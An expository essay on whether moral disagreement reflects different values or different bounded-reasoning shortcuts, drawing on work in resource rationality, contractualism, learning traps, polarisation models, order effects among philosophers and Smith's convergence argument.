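Perhaps Ana and Ben both want whatever is best for the townspeople in the long run. Ana tries to work out the effects of each decision, while Ben follows the rule that towns should keep their promises, because he thinks councils that see a good reason to break one are usually mistaken. If they do share this standard, they disagree only about methods, and with unlimited time and intelligence they would reach the same answer without either giving up a basic value.

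### Two levels of moral thinking

A theory of what makes acts right need not also be a method for choosing them. R. M. Hare built his version of utilitarianism on this distinction in 1981. Agrawal and Danks explain in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* that Hare separated a critical level of thinking, at which people select moral principles, from an intuitive level, at which they apply them to everyday situations. An "archangel" with unlimited powers of thought would use only the critical level, and a "prole" incapable of critical thought would use only the intuitive one. Real people are somewhere in between, and Hare left how they should combine the two levels as a question for psychology.

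For Hare, then, Ben's rule is a shortcut that the archangel wouldn't need. Harsanyi gave rules a larger role. As a rule utilitarian, he thought an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most welfare when everyone follows them. Agrawal and Danks illustrate the difference with an example from W. D. Ross. Keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else. If only this act's effects count, the promise should be broken. A rule utilitarian can say it should be kept, because promises would be of little use in a society where people broke them for one extra unit of good.

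This defence of promises doesn't depend on people having limited intelligence. Even a council with unlimited intelligence would be hard to trust if everyone knew it would break its word for so small a gain. So Ana and Ben could both care only about total welfare, think for as long as they liked, and still disagree about whether to judge single acts or general rules.

Critics commonly accuse rule utilitarianism of "rule worship", because it tells people to follow a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. They also argue that adding an exception for every such case makes the theory collapse into judging acts one by one. Hare joked that principles with such exceptions would soon get very long, and gave a 43-word example.

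### Why a policy can beat calculation

Cognitive scientists have since made the idea of a good shortcut more exact with the concept of *resource rationality*, which means making the best use of limited time and computation. Someone can be resource-rational while making choices that look like errors. Suppose option A is correct 10% of the time and option B 90%. Always choosing B succeeds 90% of the time, but people often choose each option in proportion to its probability, which succeeds only 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. One explanation is that they imagine a single outcome each time and act on it. This saves effort, and the loss in accuracy may be too small to justify imagining more outcomes.

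Agrawal and Danks apply this reasoning to moral maxims, which are principles that usually pick out the right act but have exceptions. Suppose the council's maxim is to keep its promises, and following it is worth 0. In a particular case, breaking the promise is equally likely to do 2N units of good or 2N units of harm, and the council could find out which by studying the case. If it discovers that breaking the promise would do good, it gains 2N. If it discovers the opposite, it keeps the promise and gets 0. Studying the case is therefore worth

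1/2 × 2N + 1/2 × 0 = N,

and the council should do it only if N is greater than the cost of the study.

Suppose the council has made 100 promises. N is 1 for 99 of them and 100 for the promise about the burial ground, and studying any case reduces utility by 5.

| Policy | 99 minor promises | Burial ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep promises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study every case | 99 × (1 − 5) = −396 | 100 − 5 = 95 | −301 |
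| Study only high-stakes cases | 0 | 95 | 95 |

Calculating every case is the worst policy even though it always identifies the best act. The third policy avoids rule worship, because the council breaks a promise when it has studied the case and found that breaking it is better. It also avoids the collapse, because the council doesn't need a detailed exception for every minor case. Agrawal and Danks compare this to chess, where good players try to control the centre of the board but give it up if they see checkmate in three moves.

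Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which could lead to an infinite regress. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate this calculation, perhaps with further rules of thumb. They cite evidence that people adjust how much they think to the stakes, but leave open how people do this.

In this model, Ana and Ben could disagree without having different values. Suppose Ana thinks breaking the burial-ground promise has a 50% chance of doing 200 units of good, while Ben thinks it has a 1% chance. Studying the matter is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 units to Ana but only 0.01 × 200 = 2 to Ben, which is less than the 5 units lost by studying it. Ben will keep the promise without studying the matter, while Ana will want to study it.

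But it doesn't show that they do share values. Agrawal and Danks assume a consequentialist standard for convenience and note that almost any other could replace it. Everyone with a limited mind needs shortcuts, whatever they are trying to achieve. If Ben valued promise-keeping for its own sake, he would still need maxims, such as never signing anything on the day he first reads it.

### Agreement instead of total welfare

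Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that the shortcuts approximate a different standard, the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could bargain. They offer this as a description of much of people's moral thinking, not as a theory of what is right.

They define "agreement" precisely using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains. Suppose Cleo and Dev must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Cleo and $2 to Dev. Giving Dev all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Cleo would have no reason to agree. The Nash solution gives them five tokens each, worth $5 to Cleo and $10 to Dev. The total is only $15, but the product, 50, is the highest possible.

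Bargaining over everything would take far too long, so people save effort in two ways. They can replace the negotiation, either by imagining what the other person would accept or by reusing an earlier agreement. They can also settle many cases at once by agreeing on how much each person's welfare should count or on a rule about how to act. On this theory, adding up welfare and following a rule such as "keep your promises" are both shortcuts. People should go back to bargaining, real or imagined, when a case is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they expect to get a better deal for themselves.

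In one of the group's experiments, participants judged whether it was acceptable to paint a neighbour's house blue in return for a large sum while the neighbour was unreachable. A model of imagined bargaining fitted their answers better than models based on rules or total welfare. It predicts that people will find painting the house acceptable if the painter gives the neighbour enough of the money that the neighbour would have agreed.

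Levine and colleagues also think their theory explains promises better than utilitarianism does, since a promise normally binds until both sides agree to drop it, even if breaking it would help someone else more. That sounds like Ben's view. But the theory has trouble with people who can't bargain. Levine and colleagues accept that it doesn't explain parents' sense of duty to their infants, or why many people object to a desperate worker's agreement to work for very low pay. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they understate how many moral judgements the theory doesn't explain. The dead can't bargain either, so if Ben thinks the town owes something to the dead themselves and not just to their families, his view is hard to explain as a shortcut to agreement.

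Levine and colleagues take inspiration from Derek Parfit, who suggested that rival moral theorists are climbing the same mountain on different sides. The philosopher Liam Murphy replies that if they are all looking for the best general rules, "it is the wrong mountain". A legislator can consider what a law would achieve because enforcement makes most people obey it. Someone deciding what is right has no reason to assume that others will follow the same principle, so Murphy thinks it is irrelevant what would happen if they accepted it. His objection applies to Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism and to some theories based on agreement.

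The bigger difficulty for the hopeful hypothesis is that its supporters have at least two standards to choose from, total welfare and mutual agreement. Keeping promises usually serves both, so two people could follow the same rule for years while approximating different standards. They would find out only in a case like the ten tokens, where more thought would lead them to different answers.

### Seeing widely or seeing far

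In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) model the limits on moral reasoning. *Breadth* is how many people, groups and relationships someone distinguishes, and *depth* is how many steps ahead they trace the consequences. In a simple version of the model, the effort required is breadth plus breadth times depth. Someone limited to 60 units of effort could track 10 things for five steps (10 + 50) or 20 things for two steps (20 + 40), but not 20 things for five steps (20 + 100).

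They illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector too. Punishment reduces polarisation at first but also causes resentment, which takes time to do its damage. The scores below measure how well each choice turns out, and higher (less negative) is better:

| Steps considered | Punish extremists only | Punish connector too |
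|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

If two moderators want exactly the same thing, one who looks two steps ahead will punish all three users, while one who looks ten steps ahead will spare the connector. Limited breadth can cause the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as one group can't punish only some of them, however far ahead the moderator looks.

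Kanwal and colleagues then describe moral theories as different ways of using a limited capacity for thought. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth. Contractualists, who look for principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject, consider a few people in great depth. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions, without calculating at the moment of choice. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and suggest that lasting moral disagreement need not mean that people have different values.

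The model's formulas don't support this for all the theories, though. The utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while the contractualist looks only at whoever does worst. If one option gives two people 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 each, the utilitarian prefers the first (10 against 8) and the contractualist prefers the second (4 against 0). Unlimited thinking wouldn't change either preference, nor would it change the deontologist's value of minus infinity for any act that breaks a rule. So the model explains how people who share a standard can disagree, but some of the theories it compares have different standards built in.

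### Would more time bring people together?

If different moral codes are shortcuts to one standard, we would expect people's verdicts to converge as they get more time and information.

Even if different moral codes are shortcuts to one standard, they needn't converge steadily. Two moderators who both look two steps ahead agree. If one learns to look ten steps ahead, they disagree until the other catches up. A period of growing disagreement therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, especially if only one side has learned something.

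If people gave up a rule after finding that it didn't serve its purpose in a particular case, that would support the view that moral codes are shortcuts to one standard. Ben, for example, might withdraw his objection on learning that the families had released the town from its promise and that nobody would trust the council any less. The support would be stronger if people who started with opposite codes reached the same answer because they now understood the consequences better, not because they were tired of arguing.

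Lasting disagreement between well-informed people who have thought hard would count against the hypothesis that different moral codes are shortcuts to one standard. Many moral philosophers, for example, have studied the same arguments for decades without agreeing. A defender could correctly reply that even decades of study fall far short of an archangel's powers, but if no realistic amount of thinking is enough, the hypothesis makes no prediction that anyone could check.

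The evidence is mixed. Caviola and Greene (2024), in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, report that people who do well on trick arithmetic questions tend to give more utilitarian answers to some moral dilemmas, though they deny that this makes utilitarianism the better theory. They also report that people value beauty, biodiversity and purity as ends in themselves, not only for their effects on well-being.

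Experiments with money give another reason for caution. In the "dictator game", one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, who must accept the decision. People usually share a smaller proportion when the sum is larger. Agrawal and Danks give the example of someone who shares $5 of $10 but $200 of $500. Their explanation is that people follow a maxim of fairness but reconsider it when more is at stake. They don't claim that people are right to override it. If this explanation is correct, thinking more can lead people towards their own interests, which differ from person to person.

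*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on Levine and colleagues, also gives reasons to doubt that computational capacity alone determines which kind of moral thinking people use. It notes that people prefer some kinds of judgement to others and that learned responses persist. If those preferences exist for reasons other than saving effort, giving people more time may not change their answers.

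### Separating values from errors

Even good evidence about what people do may not settle whether their moral codes are shortcuts to one standard. In one study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about adult siblings who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and are glad they did it. Participants condemned it but struggled to say why. Agrawal and Danks treat this response as a sensible shortcut, since incest usually carries a risk of serious harm and reconsidering the rule for one odd story isn't worth the effort. Levine and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain such judgements. Someone else might say the participants simply value purity.

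Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of problem is general. They studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, but the result applies to any observer. They divide a person into values and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those values into actions, including the person's biases and shortcuts. For any values and any behaviour, some planner connects the two, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the values were.

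Here are four accounts of Ben that can all fit everything he does:

| What Ben values | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Keeping promises for its own sake | He chooses what he values most |
| Total welfare | He uses rules about promises as a shortcut |
| Nothing at all | He acts from habit |
| The opposite of everything in the first row | He chooses what he values least |

Watching Ben for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him won't help either, since his answers are part of that behaviour.

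Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of values and planner. The last row is almost exactly as simple as the first, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. An account in which Ben values nothing and his planner just lists his behaviour is close to the simplest possible, because every correct account must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour.

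A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to record which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and his behaviour alone doesn't supply that information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen account is short. But the two minus signs are enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

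Nobody believes that Ben hates everything he appears to value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about which values are likely and what counts as good reasoning. These *normative assumptions* work well in ordinary life. If Ben votes against the small clinic because he misread the plan, everyone, including Ben, will call it a mistake.

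They work less well when people disagree about what good reasoning is. In Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Savage would consider the Allais choices an error, while Buchak would attribute them to an attitude to risk.

Resource rationality might supply the missing assumption. If people use their limited powers of thought well, an observer can rule out planners that waste them, including the one that always chooses what Ben values least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could help in theory but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also say it relies on an assumption they reject, that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality also wouldn't separate the first two rows of the table,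 because someone who values promises for their own sake can reason just as efficiently as someone who uses them as a shortcut to welfare.

The test of giving people more time has the same weakness. Suppose Ben spends a year discussing the graves with Ana and then votes for the clinic. The year might have corrected a shortcut that served him badly, or it might have made him stop caring about something he had always valued. An observer who assumes that people understand their own values better after long reflection will conclude that the year corrected a shortcut. But if Ben had known at the start how he would vote, he might well have concluded that he was going to lose something he valued.

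## How does the order of experience pull values apart?

If moral rules are partly shortcuts, people have to learn which ones to trust, partly by seeing how their own decisions turn out. But they only see how well the method they chose worked, so someone who gives up on a method early may never discover that it would have served them well.

### A trap for learners

Suppose Ana and Ben are young adults who learn in exactly the same way. They often face dilemmas in which calculating the consequences favours one option and following a moral rule favours another. Each initially values both methods at 0.5. A decision scores 1 if it turns out well and 0 if it turns out badly, and the value of the method they used then moves halfway towards that score. Next time, they use whichever method has the higher value.

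Both happen to try calculating first. It goes well for Ana and badly for Ben. Suppose Ben's failure was a fluke, and both methods always work from then on:

| After decision | Ana: calculate | Ana: follow the rule | Ben: calculate | Ben: follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

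From now on, Ana will always calculate and Ben will always follow the rule. Ben is in a learning trap. His low opinion of calculating rests on a single case, and he will never calculate again, so he gets no evidence to correct it. Learning more cautiously wouldn't have helped. If he had moved his estimates only a hundredth of the way towards each score, his estimate for calculating would have fallen to 0.495, still below 0.5.

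If the methods sometimes fail, Ben can go back to calculating, but it may take him a long time. Once the rule has worked for him, it has to fail twice in a row before its value drops below 0.25, which takes 110 decisions on average if it fails one time in ten. Ana switches to the rule the first time calculating fails, because she hasn't tried the rule and its value is still 0.5. The effects of early bad luck with a method therefore tend to last longer than those of early good luck.

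Real people are probably less rigid. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, use a similar model in which the method with the higher value is only more likely to be the one a person picks. If C is the value of calculating and R the value of following the rule, then

probability of calculating = e^(τC) / (e^(τC) + e^(τR)),

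where τ measures how consistently the person picks the higher value. Suppose the rule's value has climbed almost to 1 while calculating is still at 0.25. If τ is 1, Ben will still calculate about a third of the time, and will soon find out that it works. If τ is 10, he will calculate about once in 1,800 decisions. The trap is therefore worst for people who act most consistently on what they have learned.

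### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

Maier and colleagues tested whether people learn like this in four online experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant worked through 13 dilemmas adapted from historical events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the people below escape. Pushing him is the better choice by cost–benefit reasoning, but it breaks the rule against killing.

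After each choice, participants read an outcome that depended on their randomly assigned group. In one group, the cost–benefit choice always turned out well. Pushing the man saved the other passengers, and leaving him meant everyone drowned. In the other group, following the rule always turned out well. If the participant left the man alone, he stumbled and fell, and the others climbed to safety. If the participant pushed him, he pulled the ladder down with him and everyone drowned.

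In the first experiment, when cost–benefit choices succeeded, the share of participants making them rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following rules succeeded, the share making cost–benefit choices fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Just learning to act or to hold back couldn't explain these changes, because in some dilemmas following the rule meant taking action, such as quitting a job that involved experiments on animals.

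The learning also affected judgements outside the dilemmas. The group whose cost–benefit choices had succeeded later agreed more than the rule group with statements that it is acceptable to harm some people to help others. The groups' averages differed by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other funds conventional research. The cost–benefit group gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the rule group.

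The effect on donations is fragile. It was only 0.17 standard deviations, and the third experiment didn't detect it across the whole sample, despite having more than twice as many participants. But it appeared among participants whose choices suggested that they were learning about the two methods in general. Maier and colleagues had predicted this, since someone who learns only whether to act or hold back has learned nothing that applies to charities. In the fourth experiment, they measured attitudes and donations in what looked like an unrelated study by another university, to keep participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects appeared again among those who had learned about methods, after an average delay of about two hours.

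Nobody knows whether these effects last for days, let alone years. The researchers also scripted the outcomes so that one method always worked and the other never did, whereas real decisions have mixed results that may take years to appear. Maier and colleagues report preliminary evidence that people also learn when the better method succeeds only 70% of the time.

The experiments don't show anyone falling into a trap either, because participants who chose the losing method immediately saw it fail. The two groups were in different worlds, and each moved towards the method that worked in its own, whereas Ana and Ben live in the same world and differ only in their luck. The experiments do provide evidence that about a dozen outcomes can change how much people rely on a general way of making moral decisions.

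Maier and colleagues are hopeful about disagreements that arise this way, because people can share their experiences. Ben could escape from his trap by listening to Ana describe how well calculating has worked for her, but only if he remembered what she told him.

### Sharing reasons and forgetting them

*Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) simulates groups of 50 agents discussing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Five hundred reasons bear on the question, each with a fixed weight for one side or the other. An agent adds up the weights of the reasons it remembers and believes whichever side comes out ahead. At each step, a randomly chosen agent tells everyone one of its reasons.

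Agents with unlimited memory eventually all hold the same reasons and so reach the same view. The other agents can remember only seven reasons, so they have to forget one whenever they learn an eighth. What happens to the group depends on which one they forget. The table gives the average number of steps before everyone holds the same reasons, first when agents learn only from each other and then when each also discovers a random reason for itself at every step:

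| What agents forget | Discussion only | Discussion and outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 61,000 | About 370 |
| A random reason | 3,633 | They almost never do, but no lasting camps form |
| The weakest reason | 794 | 140 |
| The weakest reason against the side they now favour | Only 36 of 1,000 runs got there | None of 1,000 runs got there |

Agents of the last type keep what coheres with their overall view. They usually split into two camps that each become more united and more extreme. Outside information makes the split worse, although it helps agents with unlimited memory agree much faster.

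A smaller example shows how the order of reasons can cause this. Suppose there are four reasons about the clinic: two favour building it, with weights of 5 and 4, and two oppose it, with weights of 6 and 2. All four together favour building by 1. Ana and Ben can each remember only two reasons, and both keep the reasons that cohere.

Ana hears the two favourable reasons first. When she hears the opposing reason of weight 6, her total is 5 + 4 − 6 = +3, so she still favours building and forgets the opposing reason. She then hears the opposing reason of weight 2 and forgets that too, which leaves her at +9. Ben hears the opposing reasons first. When he hears the favourable reason of weight 5, his total is −6 − 2 + 5 = −3, so he still opposes building and forgets the favourable reason. He later forgets the one of weight 4 in the same way and ends at −8. Although they have heard the same four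 reasons, Ana is now certain that building is right and Ben is certain that it is wrong.

Singer and colleagues argue that this is rational for people with limited memories, although it looks like closed-mindedness. Ana always counts a new reason before deciding what to forget. If the first opposing reason she heard had weighed 10, her total would have been −1 and she would have changed sides.

Forgetting the weakest reason instead would, oddly, make Ana abandon a conclusion she had just seen her evidence support. Her three reasons together favour building by 3. If she then forgot the weakest, the 4, she would be left with 5 − 6 = −1 and would oppose building. If Ben used the same method, he would also end at −1, so they would agree with each other even though the full set of reasons favours building.

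Keeping the reasons that cohere with one's view can also go wrong. An agent that only just favours one side may forget an opposing reason of weight 6 to make room for a supporting reason of weight 0.5. Singer and colleagues therefore tried gentler versions. In one, agents keep what coheres only when their evidence is fairly one-sided. In another, they treat reasons on their own side as twice as important when deciding what to forget. With discussion alone, groups still polarised in 68% of runs under the first version and 49% under the second.

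Ana might do better to remember a running total instead of the reasons behind it. She would then reach +1 whatever order the reasons came in. But if someone repeated a reason to her, she wouldn't recognise it and would count it twice, so her total would shift towards whoever repeated themselves most.

Singer and colleagues claim only that polarisation could arise in this way, not that it usually does. Even when agents could remember half of the 100 reasons, the groups polarised in 68% of runs with discussion alone and in 82% with outside information.

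### The same news in the same order

The agents in that simulation start with different reasons, but *Voter polarization and extremism* (Eguia and Hu, 2024) shows that voters can split into opposite camps even if they start with the same beliefs and see the same news in the same order.

The model has three policies, one moderate and two extreme. Suppose the town can judge each old promise case by case, always keep its promises, or always put present needs first. Everyone agrees that judging case by case is best in ordinary times and that each of the other policies is best in certain unusual times. No one can observe which kind of times they live in, but everyone sees the same news. Most of it is uneventful, with an occasional shock such as a scandal over a broken promise or a patient's death because the town kept one.

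Suppose that in ordinary times 998 reports in 1,000 are uneventful, one is a scandal and one is a death. When keeping promises matters most, 900 are uneventful, 99 are scandals and one is a death. A scandal is strong evidence that promises matter most, because it is 99 times as likely then as in ordinary times. An uneventful report is only about 1.11 times as likely in ordinary times as when promises matter most, so it is very weak evidence that times are ordinary, and it takes 45 such reports to cancel out one scandal.

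A voter would need a good memory to keep count. Eguia and Hu assume that each additional state of mind a voter can be in reduces the voter's utility. If this reduction is small and shocks are reliable enough, a voter does best with just three states, one favouring each policy. Such a voter abandons the moderate policy at the first shock. After that, no number of uneventful reports changes the voter's mind, because each is too weak to do so alone and the voter doesn't remember it.

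At first, all voters move in the same direction. Their views diverge when the opposite kind of shock arrives, because they now have strong evidence for both extremes and can't remember how much they have for each. Voters with a strong leaning settle permanently on whichever extreme, keeping promises or putting present needs first, they would gain more from if it were the right policy. Voters without a strong leaning may switch between the extremes or return to the moderate policy for a while.

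Eguia and Hu prove that this happens, given strong enough leanings among some voters, if

c < 2 × ((1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δμ))².

Here c is the loss from choosing the wrong extreme, on a scale where the right extreme is worth about 1 and the moderate policy 0. The chance of a shock in unusual times is μ, which is 0.1 in the example, and δ is how much voters value the next period relative to the present one. The condition holds for any c below 0.55 if δ is 0.9, but only for c below 0.017 if δ is 0.99. Impatience matters because returning to the moderate policy means giving up an immediate gain for a chance to learn more later.

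Under a stricter version of the condition, the moderate policy almost certainly loses its lead in the long run, even in ordinary times, when it is best for everyone. Eguia and Hu point to surveys in which the share of Americans with moderate political views fell from 57% in 2004 to 38% in 2019, but many other things could have caused the fall. They accept that polarisation in the United States has risen and receded over the past century, so they offer the model only to explain the rises.

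People may also stop looking for information too early. The talk *Polarization and extremism emerge from rational choice* argued that extreme information often lets people make up their minds and stop looking, whereas moderate information rarely does. Moderate information is therefore underrepresented in what they see before they decide, even if they search without bias.

### The order of moral cases

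People in these models change their minds because they learn or forget something. Moral judgements can also shift with the order in which people consider cases, even when they have nothing new to learn.

The usual test uses two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In *Push*, the only way to stop it is to push a man with a heavy backpack into its path. Many people think it is acceptable to divert the boxcar but wrong to push the man. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that seeing such cases in a different order changed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

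In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for *Switch* was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for *Push* changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, only 24% of participants rated *Push* and *Switch* as equally bad when *Switch* came first, compared with 45% when *Push* came first.

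Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

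Ordinary learning seems unlikely to explain this order effect, because 77% of the philosophers already knew these cases and should have had little left to learn. Someone new to the cases who considers *Push* first might notice that *Switch* also involves killing one person to save five. Someone who rates *Switch* first has had no chance to notice this.

The evidence that order changes people's principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing *Switch* first, but only 46% after seeing *Push* first. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. Only 66 of the philosophers in the second study took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a direct comparison.

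A different change did affect philosophers' judgements about a principle in 2015. Some participants saw a version of *Push* in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Of the philosophers who saw this version, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who saw the original *Push*.

Later work suggests that training might help with some distortions. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five ways of rewording moral cases without changing anything relevant. One case involved diverting a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while moral philosophers showed no significant effect. But the difference between the two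 groups in this case would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the difference across all five cases wasn't significant either. Philosophers were clearly susceptible to the best-known effect, in which people take more risks when a choice is described by how many will die rather than how many will be saved.

These studies measure what people say within minutes of reading a short story about strangers. A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is much less than a change in values, and nobody checked whether participants still felt the same a week later. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that years of careful thought stop the order of cases from affecting someone's moral judgements.

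### Do values move, or only beliefs?

Most of this evidence concerns beliefs. Eguia and Hu's voters never change their preferences about outcomes, only their views about which policy will produce the outcomes they want. Singer and colleagues' agents agree about how much weight each reason deserves and differ only in which reasons they remember. If Ana and Ben were like these agents, they could settle their dispute by listing all the reasons and keeping the list in front of them. But they may well disagree about how much weight the promise deserves, which the list wouldn't resolve.

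The participants in Maier and colleagues' experiments also seem to have changed their beliefs more than their values. They judged the outcomes by their own standards throughout. After the second experiment, each group expected better results from the method that had worked for it. The researchers also asked participants to imagine pointing a prop gun at another actor and pulling the trigger, which resembles breaking a moral rule but harms nobody. If the rule group had come to dislike rule-breaking in itself, they should have found this more upsetting than the other group, but the researchers found no significant difference.

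Over a lifetime, though, a belief about what works could turn into a value. The simple learner at the start of this section keeps a number for each method but no record of the results behind it. Similarly, Ben might reach old age with great confidence in keeping promises and no memory of where it came from. He might then sincerely say that promises matter in themselves, and be unmoved by evidence that keeping this one no longer did any good. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people who follow rules regardless of the consequences may have learned to do so from the consequences of earlier choices, though a half-hour experiment can't show whether this happens.

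Existing values also limit what people learn from experience. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, asked participants which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups appeared as human figures inside the spots of two dice. Some participants learned from feedback that the "correct" choice was the die with more spots, and others that it was the die with fewer. When both groups contained the same number of people, participants kept applying this meaningless rule after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, participants preferred to save the larger group when the rule favoured the smaller one. Participants may only have learned which choices the researchers wanted, but the results fit the idea that experience has most influence where people's existing values don't favour either option.

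The trap also works differently if experience changes values. Ben's bad luck misled him about calculating, and he would have discovered this by trying it again, but only because he already had a standard for judging whether a decision had turned out well. Suppose instead that Ana has spent her twenties driving a sick parent to hospital and Ben his tending graves. The town calculates the costs and benefits, builds the clinic on the burial plot and saves several lives. Ana scores the result as 1, so her rating of calculating rises to 0.75. Ben scores it as 0 because the town broke its promise, so his rating falls to 0.25.

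Ana and Ben saw the same event and drew opposite lessons from it, though neither missed any evidence. Watching more decisions like this one will push them further apart. Tracing the two scores back to a hospital and a graveyard explains why they differ but doesn't show which of them is right, as with Aaronson's question about where people's priors come from.

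## Would reflection or discussion bring people to the same values?

If a hospital shaped Ana's values and a graveyard shaped Ben's, one remedy is to imagine what each would want with the knowledge and experience they missed. If they would then want the same thing, the town could aim for that.

Philosophers have built several theories on this idea. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, since he wouldn't want it if he knew. Full-information theories generalise the point. On these theories, what is good for people is what they would want for themselves if they could fully understand and imagine the lives open to them. Similarly, on ideal-observer theories of morality, such as the one Roderick Firth published in 1952, an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew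 all the non-moral facts, vividly imagined everyone's situation and favoured nobody. Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, these imagined judges give Ana and Ben a shared standard only if the judges would all agree.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith, who devised the case of the two skiers with Frank Jackson, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that reflection and discussion would bring people to the same values if they were fully rational. On his account, fully rational people have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberate correctly, and have coherent desires. He claimed that all possible fully rational beings would converge in their desires, and that nobody has a reason to do anything unless they would. Agreement among actual people is not enough, because it could be an accident. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, and morality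 rested on that agreement, then morality would be different in a world where everyone happened to want something else.

Smith prefers beer to wine and doesn't expect reason to change that. He treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, good wine at the local bar would be a reason to go there. But Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that not every preference works like this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he later comes to want to be. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an ideal. Ben's view of promises is presumably an ideal too, since he would want the town to keep its word even if he stopped caring about it. To reach the same values, rational people would therefore have to agree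 about which preferences are ideals and hold the same ideals.

Sobel also objects that, on Smith's theory, if rational beings wouldn't all come to want the same things, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting. Sobel thinks that liking chocolate is reason enough to choose it, whatever other rational beings want.

Derek Parfit was hopeful about agreement but more cautious. He wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would agree, as in mathematics. He later argued that the best versions of three rival theories coincide. On his view, the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them are also the only ones that everyone could rationally choose for everyone, and the only ones that nobody could reasonably reject. This convergence of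 theories would settle the clinic dispute only if Ana and Ben both accepted one of these tests and applied it in the same way.

Smith has since withdrawn his argument for convergence, though he still believes in convergence itself. He had expected careful reasoning to bring people's moral beliefs together and their desires to follow. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) explains why the argument fails, using two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers everything the other says and makes their own beliefs as coherent as possible, yet Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two must have relied on bad premises, but nobody can say which one without already knowing which moral view is correct.

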